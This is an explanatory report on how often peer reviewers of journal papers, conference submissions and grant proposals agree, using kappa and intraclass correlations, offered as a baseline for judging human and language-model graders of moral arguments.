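# Peer Reviewer Agreement as a Baseline for Grading Moral Arguments

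## What is being graded, and how is agreement between graders measured?

In peer review, scholars judge one another's work before a journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. Since the 1960s, researchers have checked how often two reviewers of the same paper or proposal reach the same judgement, and they have usually found only modest agreement. Philosophers now write standards that researchers use to grade moral reasoning, and language models often do the grading. Agreement between peer reviewers is an obvious candidate for a baseline when deciding how closely such graders ought to agree.

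A moral argument, in what follows, is a written case for a moral conclusion, and the grade is for the quality of its reasoning, whatever the grader thinks of the verdict. Take this one:

> Hospitals should not fine patients who miss appointments. Some are too ill to come or cannot pay for transport, and it is wrong to punish people for what they cannot help.

Suppose two philosophers, Ruth and Paul, score the argument from 1 to 10. Ruth gives it 7 because the principle is plausible, the facts bear on it, and the writer needs only two sentences. Paul gives it 4 because the premises concern some patients while the conclusion covers all of them, and the writer never considers a fine with exemptions. He also opposes the fines. Ruth noticed the same gap but thought it was easy to repair. So they understand the argument the same way but disagree about how much the gap should lower the score.

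### Referees, rubrics and model judges

An editor usually sends a promising paper to two or three scholars in the field, the referees. Each reads it separately, writes a report and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor then decides. Funders do much the same but tend to ask for numerical scores. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied four Norwegian funders whose reviewers score every application from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

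A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights, that a grader uses to score a text. MoReBench, a 2025 test of moral reasoning in language models, has a rubric for each of its dilemmas. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes how professional philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma and weighted each criterion by importance. A criterion might be that the response lists the people the decision affects. If Ruth and Paul had used a rubric that took exactly three points off for a conclusion that claims more than its premises support, they would have had much less room to differ.

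A model judge is a language model that scores or ranks texts. It usually receives the text, the criteria and scoring instructions, and outputs a grade (*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, 2026). In MoReBench, the judge receives a response and one criterion at a time, and returns yes or no. Other judges compare texts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) gave a model two arguments about the same dilemma and had it choose the better one on logic, on rhetoric, on dialectic (roughly, how well an argument serves a debate) and overall. They ran every pair in both orders because such a judge may prefer a text merely for its position.

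### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how close different graders' scores for the same text are. It is an absolute quantity, measured in points on a numerical scale. Ruth and Paul, for example, are three points apart. Hesselberg and colleagues measured agreement as the distance between each reviewer's score for an application and the average score for that application.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the texts, as opposed to differences between graders or chance, so it depends on how much the texts vary. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with weighing scales. An error of half a kilo hardly matters for adults, whose weights run from about 50 kg to more than 100 kg, but it makes the same scales unsuitable for newborn babies, who weigh between about 1.5 and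 5 kg. Similarly, two graders who typically differ by three points can still separate good arguments from dreadful ones when quality varies widely, but they can tell almost nothing apart when every argument deserves a 6 or a 7. Statisticians call such a narrow spread range restriction.

Some disagreement between experts is legitimate, since they bring different knowledge to the text. Hesselberg and colleagues agree but insist on a limit. They draw a comparison with a thermometer. If two readings of the same body temperature, taken moments apart, differ by 3 °C, nobody can trust the thermometer, however good the reason for the variation.

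Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Graders can agree on scores that are not valid. If two graders both gave high marks for polished prose, their scores would agree, but they would measure the quality of the prose. Reliability statistics are therefore not evidence of validity, as *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, a guide to designing measurement instruments, states explicitly.

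De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small language model to write moral arguments, using its own judgements of argument quality as the reward, and then tested its verdicts on moral questions not used in this training. The model became much more consistent with itself. Reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of the ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% after. But its rate of siding with whoever was telling the story barely changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after), and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

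Rubrics have the same weakness, because a judge that applies a flawed rubric with perfect consistency reproduces the flaw every time. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human-written rubrics they examined in MoReBench did not meet the benchmark's own requirement of generality. Rewriting those rubrics to meet it raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

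The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose referees A and B read the same 100 papers and each accept 20.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| **A rejects** | 13 | 67 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Referees A and B agree on 7 + 67 = 74 papers, so percent agreement is 74%. Two referees who each accepted 20 papers at random would be expected to agree on 68%, because they would both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the papers and both reject 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The University of York's teaching page *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives a more extreme example, in which an observer who says no to every case agrees 80% of the time with a colleague who says yes to 20 cases in 100. Likewise, a referee who rejected every paper unread would agree with A on 80% of them, more often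 than B does.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the standard correction. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the two referees, κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce, which is the score the referee who rejects everything gets.

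It is easy to misread the result. A kappa of 0.19 does not mean that the referees agreed on 19 more papers in every hundred than chance would give. The surplus is six papers, out of a possible 32. (The example is not far from life: Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, put the average kappa in studies of journal refereeing at 0.17.)

As de Vet and colleagues argue, kappa, though known as a measure of agreement, is a measure of reliability because its correction for chance depends on how the verdicts are spread over the categories. When nearly every case falls into one category, kappa can be very low even if the raters almost always agree. For example, two raters in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) agreed on 98% of items with a kappa of 0.00.

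### The intraclass correlation

Kappa in its basic form suits verdicts such as accept and reject, where a miss is a miss. Numerical scores carry more information, since a 6 is closer to a 7 than a 2 is. For them the standard coefficient is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is simply the definition of reliability written as a ratio of variances (a variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean):

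ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + error variance)

The variance between texts measures how much their panel consensus scores differ, where the panel consensus is the average score that a very large panel of comparable experts would give. Error variance covers everything else that affects a grade, such as a grader's harshness, dislike of analogies or bad mood. If the variance between a set of moral arguments is 3 and the error variance is 7, the ICC is 3/(3 + 7), or 0.3. Hesselberg and colleagues likewise interpret an ICC of 0.75 for grant applications to mean that three quarters of the variance in the ratings comes from the applications, and the rest from the reviewers and from circumstances such as the order in which they read.

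If scores follow a bell curve, two graders with an agreement of 0.3 will put a randomly chosen pair of arguments in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.75, they will do so about 77% of the time.

Nobody can observe the panel consensus directly, so statisticians infer the variance between texts from what the graders' scores have in common. If every philosopher on a panel overrates arguments that mention Kant, the shared mistake counts as a real difference between the arguments, and the ICC goes up. No reliability coefficient can detect such correlated errors.

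The ICC also has several forms. *Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), the classic article, gives guidelines for choosing among six, and *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten. Much of the difference between them is in whether a grader's general severity counts as error. Suppose Ruth gives five arguments 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and Paul gives the same five 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Paul's scores are always three points lower, so the two rankings are identical and the "consistency" form of the ICC is a perfect 1. The "absolute agreement" form counts the three-point gap as error and is only 0.36. The consistency form is suitable if only the ranking matters, but not if there is a pass mark of 6, because Ruth passes all five arguments and Paul passes two.

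### One grader or a panel

Everything so far concerns single-rater reliability, the reliability of one grader's score. Averaging several graders does better, because a harsh mark from one tends to cancel a generous mark from another. In the example above, with a variance between texts of 3 and an error variance of 7, the average of seven graders keeps the 3 and divides the 7 by seven. The ratio becomes 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. This is panel reliability, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives it for any number of graders. If r is the single-rater reliability and k the number of graders,

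panel reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single grader's reliability is r = 0.3, the average of k = 7 graders has a reliability of 2.1/2.8, or 0.75. Three graders would reach 0.56, and it would take 21 to reach 0.90, so each added grader helps less than the one before. Hesselberg and colleagues cite single-rater figures between 0.17 and 0.37 from earlier studies of grant review, and calculate that a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. These calculations assume that the graders' errors are independent, since averaging does not reduce a bias that the whole panel shares.

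In this example, the single-rater figure of 0.30 and the panel figure of 0.75 describe the same seven people doing the same work, so the two kinds of figure should not be compared directly. Researchers can easily make this mistake when they evaluate a model judge, because they tend to test the model against the average of their human graders, which is the best standard they have, and then look up how well the humans agreed with each other. An eighth philosopher who graded exactly as well as the other seven would have scores that correlate at 0.30 with those of any one colleague and at 0.47 with the average of the seven. A model that graded equally well would also correlate at 0.47 with the average, and comparing that with the humans' 0.30 would make it seem to beat the experts when it had only equalled them.

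Two recent studies of model judges illustrate the problem with comparing a model's agreement with averaged human ratings to the agreement between individual humans. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support replies from chatbots on several traits. On the hardest trait, the experts reached a kappa of 0.40 with each other, while two model judges scored 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. The paper warns against concluding that the models outperformed the humans. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges agreed more closely with the mean of three human raters than the humans agreed with each other on one quality of answers to cultural questions. That advantage disappeared when each model was compared with one human at a time, with an average correlation of 0.418 between models and humans and 0.474 between humans.

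### What counts as good

Researchers often describe these coefficients in words. The best-known labels for kappa come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls agreement "poor" below zero, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch devised the scale to discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was, and they called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". Later users have sometimes changed the labels. The two referees' kappa of 0.19 is "slight" agreement according to Landis and Koch but "poor" agreement in the version on the York page.

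The ICC threshold cited most often is 0.75, which Hesselberg and colleagues give as the common definition of "good". Koo and Li also start "good" at 0.75, with "moderate" from 0.5 and "excellent" from 0.9. Cicchetti's widely used 1994 scale starts "excellent" at 0.75, and *Measuring what matters in healthcare* mentions a set of quality criteria that accepts 0.70 as sufficient. None of these thresholds comes from a calculation, and Koo and Li say that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They also recommend applying the labels to the whole confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, because an estimate from a few dozen texts can easily fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

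How much reliability is enough depends on what the score is for, and a reliability label is meaningless unless we know whether it describes one grader's score or a panel's average. On Koo and Li's scale, the philosophers with a single-rater reliability of 0.3 are "poor" graders individually, but the average score of any seven of them has "good" reliability.

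## How often do peer reviewers agree about the same work?

### Two referees, one manuscript

The broadest evidence on single reviewers is a 2010 meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues, the first on journal refereeing. They found 84 studies, published between 1966 and 2008, that compared independent reviews of the same manuscript. The 48 studies with enough information to pool supplied 70 coefficients and covered 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34, so about a third of the variance in referees' scores reflected differences between the manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17.

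The 0.34 comes from a random-effects model, which estimates the average reliability while allowing the true reliability to differ from study to study. Small studies therefore count for nearly as much as large ones. A fixed-effects model assumes that every study measures the same underlying reliability, so it gives large studies far more weight, and it yields 0.23. That assumption is false here, because the studies differ by much more than sampling error can explain, but the lower estimate still shows that the large studies found less agreement than the small ones.

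A regression confirms this, with expected reliability falling from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues blame publication bias, because studies that find low agreement seem to need a larger sample to get published than studies that find high agreement. Studies that didn't describe their rating scale, which Bornmann and colleagues take as a sign of poor quality, also reported higher agreement. For both reasons, 0.34 is probably too high.

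One step in the method, by contrast, tends to lower the estimate. Nine of the 44 coefficients behind the 0.34 are ordinary correlations between two referees' scores. Such a correlation is already a rough estimate of single-rater reliability, but the meta-analysis squares it, so 0.5 becomes 0.25. This makes little difference, since the paper's own regression puts the average of the other 35 coefficients, which are true ICCs, at about 0.34 as well.

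A kappa of 0.17 means that reviewers achieved 17% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Bornmann and colleagues wrongly say it means that reviewers agreed on 17% more of the manuscripts than chance would predict. Even if each referee accepted half of the manuscripts, they would agree on only eight or nine more in every 100 than chance would predict.

Bornmann and colleagues also found no significant association between agreement and the discipline, the decade, the type of text (abstract or full paper) or whether authors' names were hidden from referees. Parts of this test were weak, because only three of the 44 coefficients came from journals known to hide authors' names, and none of the discipline categories covers the humanities.

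Agreement also varies a good deal between journals. *Reproducibility of peer review in clinical neuroscience* (Rothwell and Martyn, 2000) examined two journals that routinely sent each paper to two reviewers. On whether to accept, revise or reject, Journal A's reviewers had a kappa of 0.08 over 179 consecutive papers, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Journal B's had a kappa of 0.28 over 116 papers. The reviewers also rated each paper's priority for publication as low, medium or high, and Journal A's kappa for these ratings was −0.12, slightly worse than chance.

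The editors still relied on these reviews. At Journal A, the odds of publication were 73 times higher when both reviewers recommended acceptance than when they disagreed or recommended rejection, and at Journal B they were 51 times higher. Publication in Journal A therefore depended heavily on two recommendations that were almost unrelated to each other.

Rothwell and Martyn also looked at two neuroscience conferences, where several reviewers scored each abstract from 1 to 6. Differences between the abstracts accounted for only 10–20% of the variance in scores.

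### Grant proposals with two sets of reviewers

Editors and funders usually combine several reviews, so comparing individual referees does not show how often the final decision would change. Measuring that requires running the whole review process twice.

Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon compared two sets of reviews of the same grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and published the results in *Science* in 1981. *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes the design. The study used 150 proposals, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of the proposals in each field and declined the rest. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then obtained a second set of postal reviews, similar to the NSF's own, from about four reviewers per proposal.

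By their count, the second set of reviews reversed the NSF's decision in 25% of cases. They concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on the proposal and its author, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw". Since the NSF had funded half the sample, tossing a coin would have reversed 50% of the decisions, so 25% is midway between chance and perfect agreement. Garfield (1993) reports in *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4* that the Coles put the share at perhaps 25 to 30% for the NSF as a whole.

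Harnad objected to the word "reversal". The researchers ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, first by the average rating from the NSF's reviewers and then by the average rating from the new reviewers. They counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, but nobody made a second funding decision. When deciding what to fund, the NSF's programme directors also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they had the advice of a panel. They did not normally choose from a pool in which half the proposals were fundable.

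More importantly, Harnad argued that the reversals add nothing to the correlation between the two sets of average ratings in the same study, which was 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics. The arithmetic supports him, because if ratings follow a bell curve, correlations of that size imply that 27–30% of proposals will land in different halves of the two rankings. So "a quarter of decisions reversed" and "a correlation of at least 0.6" describe the same amount of agreement, although the first sounds worse.

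There is a third way to describe it, which sounds worse than either. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, gives the single-rater reliability of the same reviews:

| Reviews | Chemical dynamics | Economics | Solid-state physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Second set | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Second set, applicants' names removed | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

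These figures are about half the size of the correlations above because they describe one reviewer, while the correlations describe the average of about four. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single reviewer. In solid-state physics, the NSF's reviewers had a single-rater reliability of 0.32, and each proposal had an average of 3.84 reviewers. The formula predicts a panel reliability of 0.64, and the two panels' averages correlated at 0.62.

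Reviewers did not agree more when the applicants' names were removed, and in chemical dynamics they agreed less. The physicists did not agree more than the economists, which Garfield considers one of the study's most surprising results. In a comment printed with Cicchetti's article, Stephen Cole argues that low consensus is normal at the research frontier of every scientific discipline.

### Conference papers with two committees

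Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees each review the same tenth of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports what they found.

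In the 2021 experiment, the chairs picked 10% of papers at random and gave each one two area chairs (the senior members who recommend a decision) and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then split these people at random between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the authors did and had instructions to answer each set of reviews separately.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
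|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Kappa, from these counts | about 0.33 | about 0.35 |

The two experiments had nearly the same results. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of all papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers, and about 77% of the papers accepted by one would have been rejected by the other.

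Rejections look much more dependable than acceptances because most papers are rejected, so committees often agree on rejections by chance. In 2021, one committee would have accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. Random decisions at the same overall acceptance rate would have let in 22.7% of them, so the committees improved on chance by about a third, as they did with acceptances. High rejection rates probably also explain part of why Cicchetti found that journal referees agreed on 70–78% of rejections but only 44–66% of acceptances.

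The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in the 2021 experiment include 118 that were withdrawn after the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreements, which is reasonable because authors mostly withdraw papers with bad reviews. Without them, the share of split decisions rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to about 0.31. Some authors also put more effort into defending whichever copy had the better scores, which could have made the committees disagree more often. However, in the 50 most obvious cases, where authors commented only on the higher-scoring copy, only two papers were accepted.

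Many of the split decisions concerned borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a level, and counting those near misses as agreement reduces the split decisions from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their seniors the other committee's reviews for papers with split decisions. Of those who replied, 48% said the paper could have gone either way, 45% stood by their own decision and 7% thought the other committee had been right. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two committees reached opposite verdicts.

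The committees agreed least about the top papers. One set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Agreement was almost as poor on a question closer to ethics, whether a paper needed a separate ethics review. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, again with three in common. Percent agreement is 96% because they flagged so few papers, but kappa is only about 0.11.

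In 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. The 2014 correlation was similar, at 0.55. A NeurIPS paper usually had four reviewers in 2021 (Huang 2026, *The Review Lottery*). From this and the 0.575 correlation, the Spearman-Brown formula run backwards gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.25, close to the meta-analysis's lower estimate.

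Reviewers who discuss a paper tend to converge, but here discussion raised the correlation between committees by only 0.011. Convergence is a problem for Huang's estimate of how often two committees would have split at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The estimate uses public scores, which reviewers finalise after discussion, and it counts any convergence as if it reflected the paper's quality. When Huang tested the method on NeurIPS 2021, it predicted split decisions on 21.9% of the papers that reached a decision, compared with the actual 26.6%.

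With that caveat, Huang estimates that two ICLR committees would have disagreed about accepting 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. Submissions grew from 489 to 11,663 over that period, but there is no robust evidence that decisions became less consistent.

### Four Norwegian funders

Hesselberg and colleagues published the largest recent study in September 2026. They collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications to four Norwegian funders, dating from 2013 to 2024. After exclusions for reasons such as missing data or too few comparable reviews per application, they analysed 89,284 reviews by 3,974 reviewers.

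Their abstract describes reliability as "moderate", with average ICCs from 0.50 to 0.65. Next to the 0.34 from the meta-analysis, this looks like a big improvement. It isn't, because the Norwegian figures are for panels and the 0.34 is for one referee. Hesselberg and colleagues report both kinds in the body of the paper:

| Funder | Average reviewers per application | Single-rater ICC | Panel ICC |
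|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.68 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.48 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3.48 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.58 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The figures comparable to 0.34 are therefore 0.18 to 0.29. Conversely, a panel of four journal referees with a single-rater reliability of 0.34 would have a panel reliability of 0.67, slightly above the highest figure among the funders. With the lower single-rater estimate of 0.23, the panel's reliability would be 0.54.

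On the seven-point scale, the average review was only 0.57 points from its application's mean score. But the scores were bunched together, with an overall standard deviation of 1.08, so even small differences between reviewers could change the order of the applications. Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements of the four and also the lowest ICC, an example of range restriction.

Hesselberg and colleagues then tried to find out where the disagreement came from. They divided the variance in each score's distance from its application's mean into components:

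| Source | Share of the variance in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between reviewers | 3.1% |
| Differences between applications | 24.1% |
| Differences between funding programmes | 0.5% |
| Differences between funders | 17.0% |
| Residual | 55.2% |

The funder share is almost entirely due to the Kavli Trust, which had only twelve reviewers. Without it, that share drops to 0.5%.

The 24.1% is a share of the variance in *disagreement*, and it means that some applications divide their reviewers more than others do. It is not an ICC like the Research Council's 0.23, which is a share of the variance in *scores*, even though the two numbers are close.

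The 3.1% also does not, on its own, rule out harsh and lenient reviewers as the main problem, though Hesselberg and colleagues take it as evidence that they are not. If half of all reviewers always scored one point too high and the other half one point too low, every reviewer would be about equally far from the mean on average. The reviewer share would then be close to zero, even though harshness and leniency caused all of the disagreement.

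However, the study has better evidence for the same conclusion. Adjusting the scores to remove each reviewer's general harshness or leniency reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from how particular reviewers react to particular applications, or from chance variation such as a reviewer's mood that day. The study cannot separate these two because no reviewer scored the same application twice.

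If moral arguments are like grant applications in this respect, Paul's 4 and Ruth's 7 for the same argument are a poor guide to how their scores will differ on the next one, where Paul may well give the higher score.

The other factors in the study made little difference. Reviewers whom the funders had chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, which was the largest of these effects and the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. Disagreement also fell by about 12% over ten years.

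### The figures side by side

The table below summarizes the main results. The kappas are not directly comparable with the ICCs and correlations, because reducing a score to a verdict such as accept or reject discards information. At NeurIPS in 2021, for example, the same committees had a correlation of 0.59 on their final scores and a kappa of about 0.35 on their decisions. The results for numerical scores are fairly consistent across fields and decades. Single-rater reliability is mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and for panels of about four reviewers it is between 0.5 and 0.7.

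| Study | Material | Coefficient | Single-rater or panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornmann and colleagues | Journal manuscripts and abstracts, 44 coefficients | ICC 0.34 (random effects), 0.23 (fixed effects) | Single-rater |
| Bornmann and colleagues | Journal manuscripts and abstracts, 26 coefficients | Kappa 0.17 | Single-rater |
| Rothwell and Martyn | 179 and 116 neuroscience papers | Kappa 0.08 and 0.28 | Single-rater |
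| Rothwell and Martyn | Abstracts at two neuroscience conferences | 10–20% of score variance between abstracts | Single-rater |
| Cole, Cole and Simon, figures from Cicchetti | 150 NSF grant proposals | ICC 0.18 to 0.37 | Single-rater |
| Cole, Cole and Simon, figures from Harnad | The same 150 proposals | Correlation 0.60 to 0.66 | Panel |
| Cortes and Lawrence | 166 NeurIPS papers, 2014 | Correlation 0.55; kappa about 0.33 | Panel |
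| Beygelzimer and colleagues | 882 NeurIPS papers, 2021 | Correlation 0.59; kappa about 0.35 | Panel |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 Norwegian grant applications | ICC 0.18 to 0.29 | Single-rater |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | The same 24,690 applications | ICC 0.50 to 0.65 | Panel |

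## What is known about agreement in philosophy and the humanities?

None of the figures in that table is specific to philosophy, and the 2010 meta-analysis has no humanities category. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, noted that the large literature on peer review covered other humanities but not philosophy. They could cite only two partial exceptions: a 1971 comparison of rejection rates that included five philosophy journals, and interviews with fellowship panels in which two of the 84 panellists were philosophers.

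One reason for the gap is that philosophy journals seldom keep records. Twenty journals supplied figures for *A Little Rough Data About Journal Refereeing in Philosophy* (2022), an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Almost all of them had to compile the figures specially, and in many cases editors judged the task impossible or too time-consuming.

Philosophers do have strong impressions of their referees, though. In 2024 the editors of the philosophy journal *Ergo* stopped inviting major revisions, partly in the hope of receiving more polished papers. One commenter on Daily Nous' *Ergo Eliminates “Major Revisions” Option for Editors and Referees* (2024) suspected that polishing would not help, because many authors believe that referees' preferences vary too widely for any paper to please nearly all of them. Another described a paper that one journal rejected after a single, very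 negative report, but that three referees at an equally good journal reviewed positively.

Stories like this would be common in any field where reviewers agree as little as they do in the studies above, so they cannot show that philosophers agree less than neuroscientists or economists.

### Decisions that rest on one referee

Lee and Schunn surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals in 2009 and received 17 replies. About 63% of the editors sometimes decided on the basis of a single review. About 25% sometimes used three or more, but at least half of these said that they did not normally do so. Psychology had moved in the opposite direction. Journals of the American Psychological Association went from two reviewers in the 1950s to between three and five in the 1990s. (With so few replies, one editor more or less changes the philosophy percentages by about six points.)

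Single reviews seem to have remained common. The American Philosophical Association hosts a survey site where authors report their experiences with journals. Reports for the *Journal of Philosophy* average 1.5 reviewers, so some of those papers must have had fewer than two. Authors choose whether to report, however, so they may not be typical.

Even if philosophers agree as much as reviewers in other fields do, the number of referees affects how consistent journals' decisions are. Suppose single-rater reliability is 0.3 in every field, so the average of four reviews has a reliability of 0.63. A philosopher who sends the same paper to two journals, each with one referee, is more likely to get contradictory decisions than a psychologist whose journals use four. The philosopher might wrongly attribute this to unusually erratic standards among philosophy referees rather than to the smaller number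 of referees per paper.

Philosophy editors also give negative reviews more weight than positive ones. About 40% of those in the survey never or rarely accepted a paper that had received one negative review, whereas only 20% said they do not reject a paper that has received one positive review. One negative review can therefore keep out a paper that other referees would have liked. Lee and Schunn suggest that high rejection rates may partly explain this weighting. Rejection rates averaged 92% at the 11 philosophy journals that answered a follow-up question, compared with 78% at 13 leading psychology journals.

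The survey also shows why agreement between philosophy referees could be misleading even if someone measured it. Half of the editors gave some thought to choosing a referee who opposed the author's view, and 38% to choosing referees who differed from each other. Suppose an editor sends a paper on taxation to a libertarian and a socialist, hoping that each will notice what the other misses. They will probably agree less than two political philosophers picked at random. A low coefficient would then partly reflect the editor's choice of referees and would understate how well philosophers in general agree.

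### Harsh reviews

Lee and Schunn also used reviews from the 2007 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, to which both philosophers and psychologists submit papers. They obtained 423 reviews of 221 papers, 53 by philosophers and 168 by psychologists. Two coders rated the positive and negative comments in each review on five-point scales, without knowing the reviewer's discipline or recommendation.

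Philosophy reviews were about as positive and as negative as psychology reviews overall, but the coders found at least one inflammatory comment in 13% of philosophy reviews, compared with 7% of psychology reviews. Almost a third of the philosophy reviews that recommended rejection contained one. The conference rejected about 41% of philosophy papers and 20% of psychology papers, although it set no quota for either.

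Lee and Schunn report a reliability of over 90%, but this measures how consistently the two coders classified comments in a sample of 100 reviews, not how much the conference's reviewers agreed. They do not report how often two reviewers of the same submission made the same recommendation.

Harsh reviewers can still agree with each other. If every philosopher took two points off every paper, their scores would be as close together as before. But rejecting more papers can produce more split verdicts even when kappa stays the same. Suppose individual reviewers at the conference rejected 41% of philosophy papers and 20% of psychology papers, with a kappa of 0.17 in both disciplines. Two philosophers would disagree on about 40% of the papers they both reviewed, and two psychologists on about 27%. The philosophers would disagree more often because chance alone splits more verdicts when acceptances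 and rejections are closer to equal in number.

### *Ergo*'s referees

Jonathan Weisberg, a philosopher at the University of Toronto and a managing editor of *Ergo* at the time, has analysed the journal's own records. According to Daily Nous' *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (2017), Weisberg found that women recommended rejection or major revision slightly more often than men. The difference was well within what chance would produce. In the comments Tom Hurka, a former journal editor, offered the impression that younger referees are tougher than older ones, and Weisberg replied that this was a piece of folk wisdom still in need of a test. Daily Nous also covered an analysis by Weisberg of *Ergo*'s referee data under the title *How Bad Is Reviewer 2, Actually?*

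Any agreement figure from *Ergo* would need careful interpretation because its editors screen submissions before review. Under the journal's peer review policy, an area editor sends a submission to referees only if it seems to have at least a 50% chance of acceptance, and about a third of submissions meet that standard. The weakest papers, on which referees would most easily agree, therefore tend not to reach referees and be counted in the figure.

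The policy also normally requires two reports, but an editor may reject a paper if the first report is negative. This can lower measured agreement even if the referees' judgments stay the same. Referees A and B from the first section agreed on 74 of 100 papers, with a kappa of 0.19. Suppose that A always reports first and the editor rejects every paper that A rejects. B then reads only the 20 papers that A accepted, and accepts 7 of them. Among papers with two reports, the referees agree only 35% of the time and their kappa is 0.

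The missing papers are the 80 that A rejected, 67 of which B would also have rejected. The real distortion would be smaller, because *Ergo*'s editors do not have to reject after one negative report and will sometimes have both reports before they decide. The problem extends beyond *Ergo*, since some of the editors in Lee and Schunn's survey asked for another review only after receiving a positive one, which also removes agreed rejections from the record.

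### Grant proposals by field

Funders keep better records than philosophy journals, and they often use the same scale for every discipline. Researchers can therefore compare the humanities directly with the sciences, although they cannot look at philosophy alone.

Reviewers for the Australian Research Council agreed about as much in the social sciences and humanities as in science. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, cite single-rater reliabilities of 0.21 for the social sciences and humanities combined and 0.19 for science. With four reviewers per proposal, the panel reliabilities would be about 0.52 and 0.48.

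Mutz and colleagues' own study covers 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund between 1999 and 2009. External reviewers gave each proposal an overall rating from 0 to 100, with 23,414 ratings in all. The humanities had the highest reliability of the five fields below:

| Field | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|
| Humanities | 0.319 |
| Natural sciences | 0.255 |
| Human medicine | 0.229 |
| Social sciences | 0.213 |
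| Biosciences | 0.183 |
| All proposals | 0.259 |

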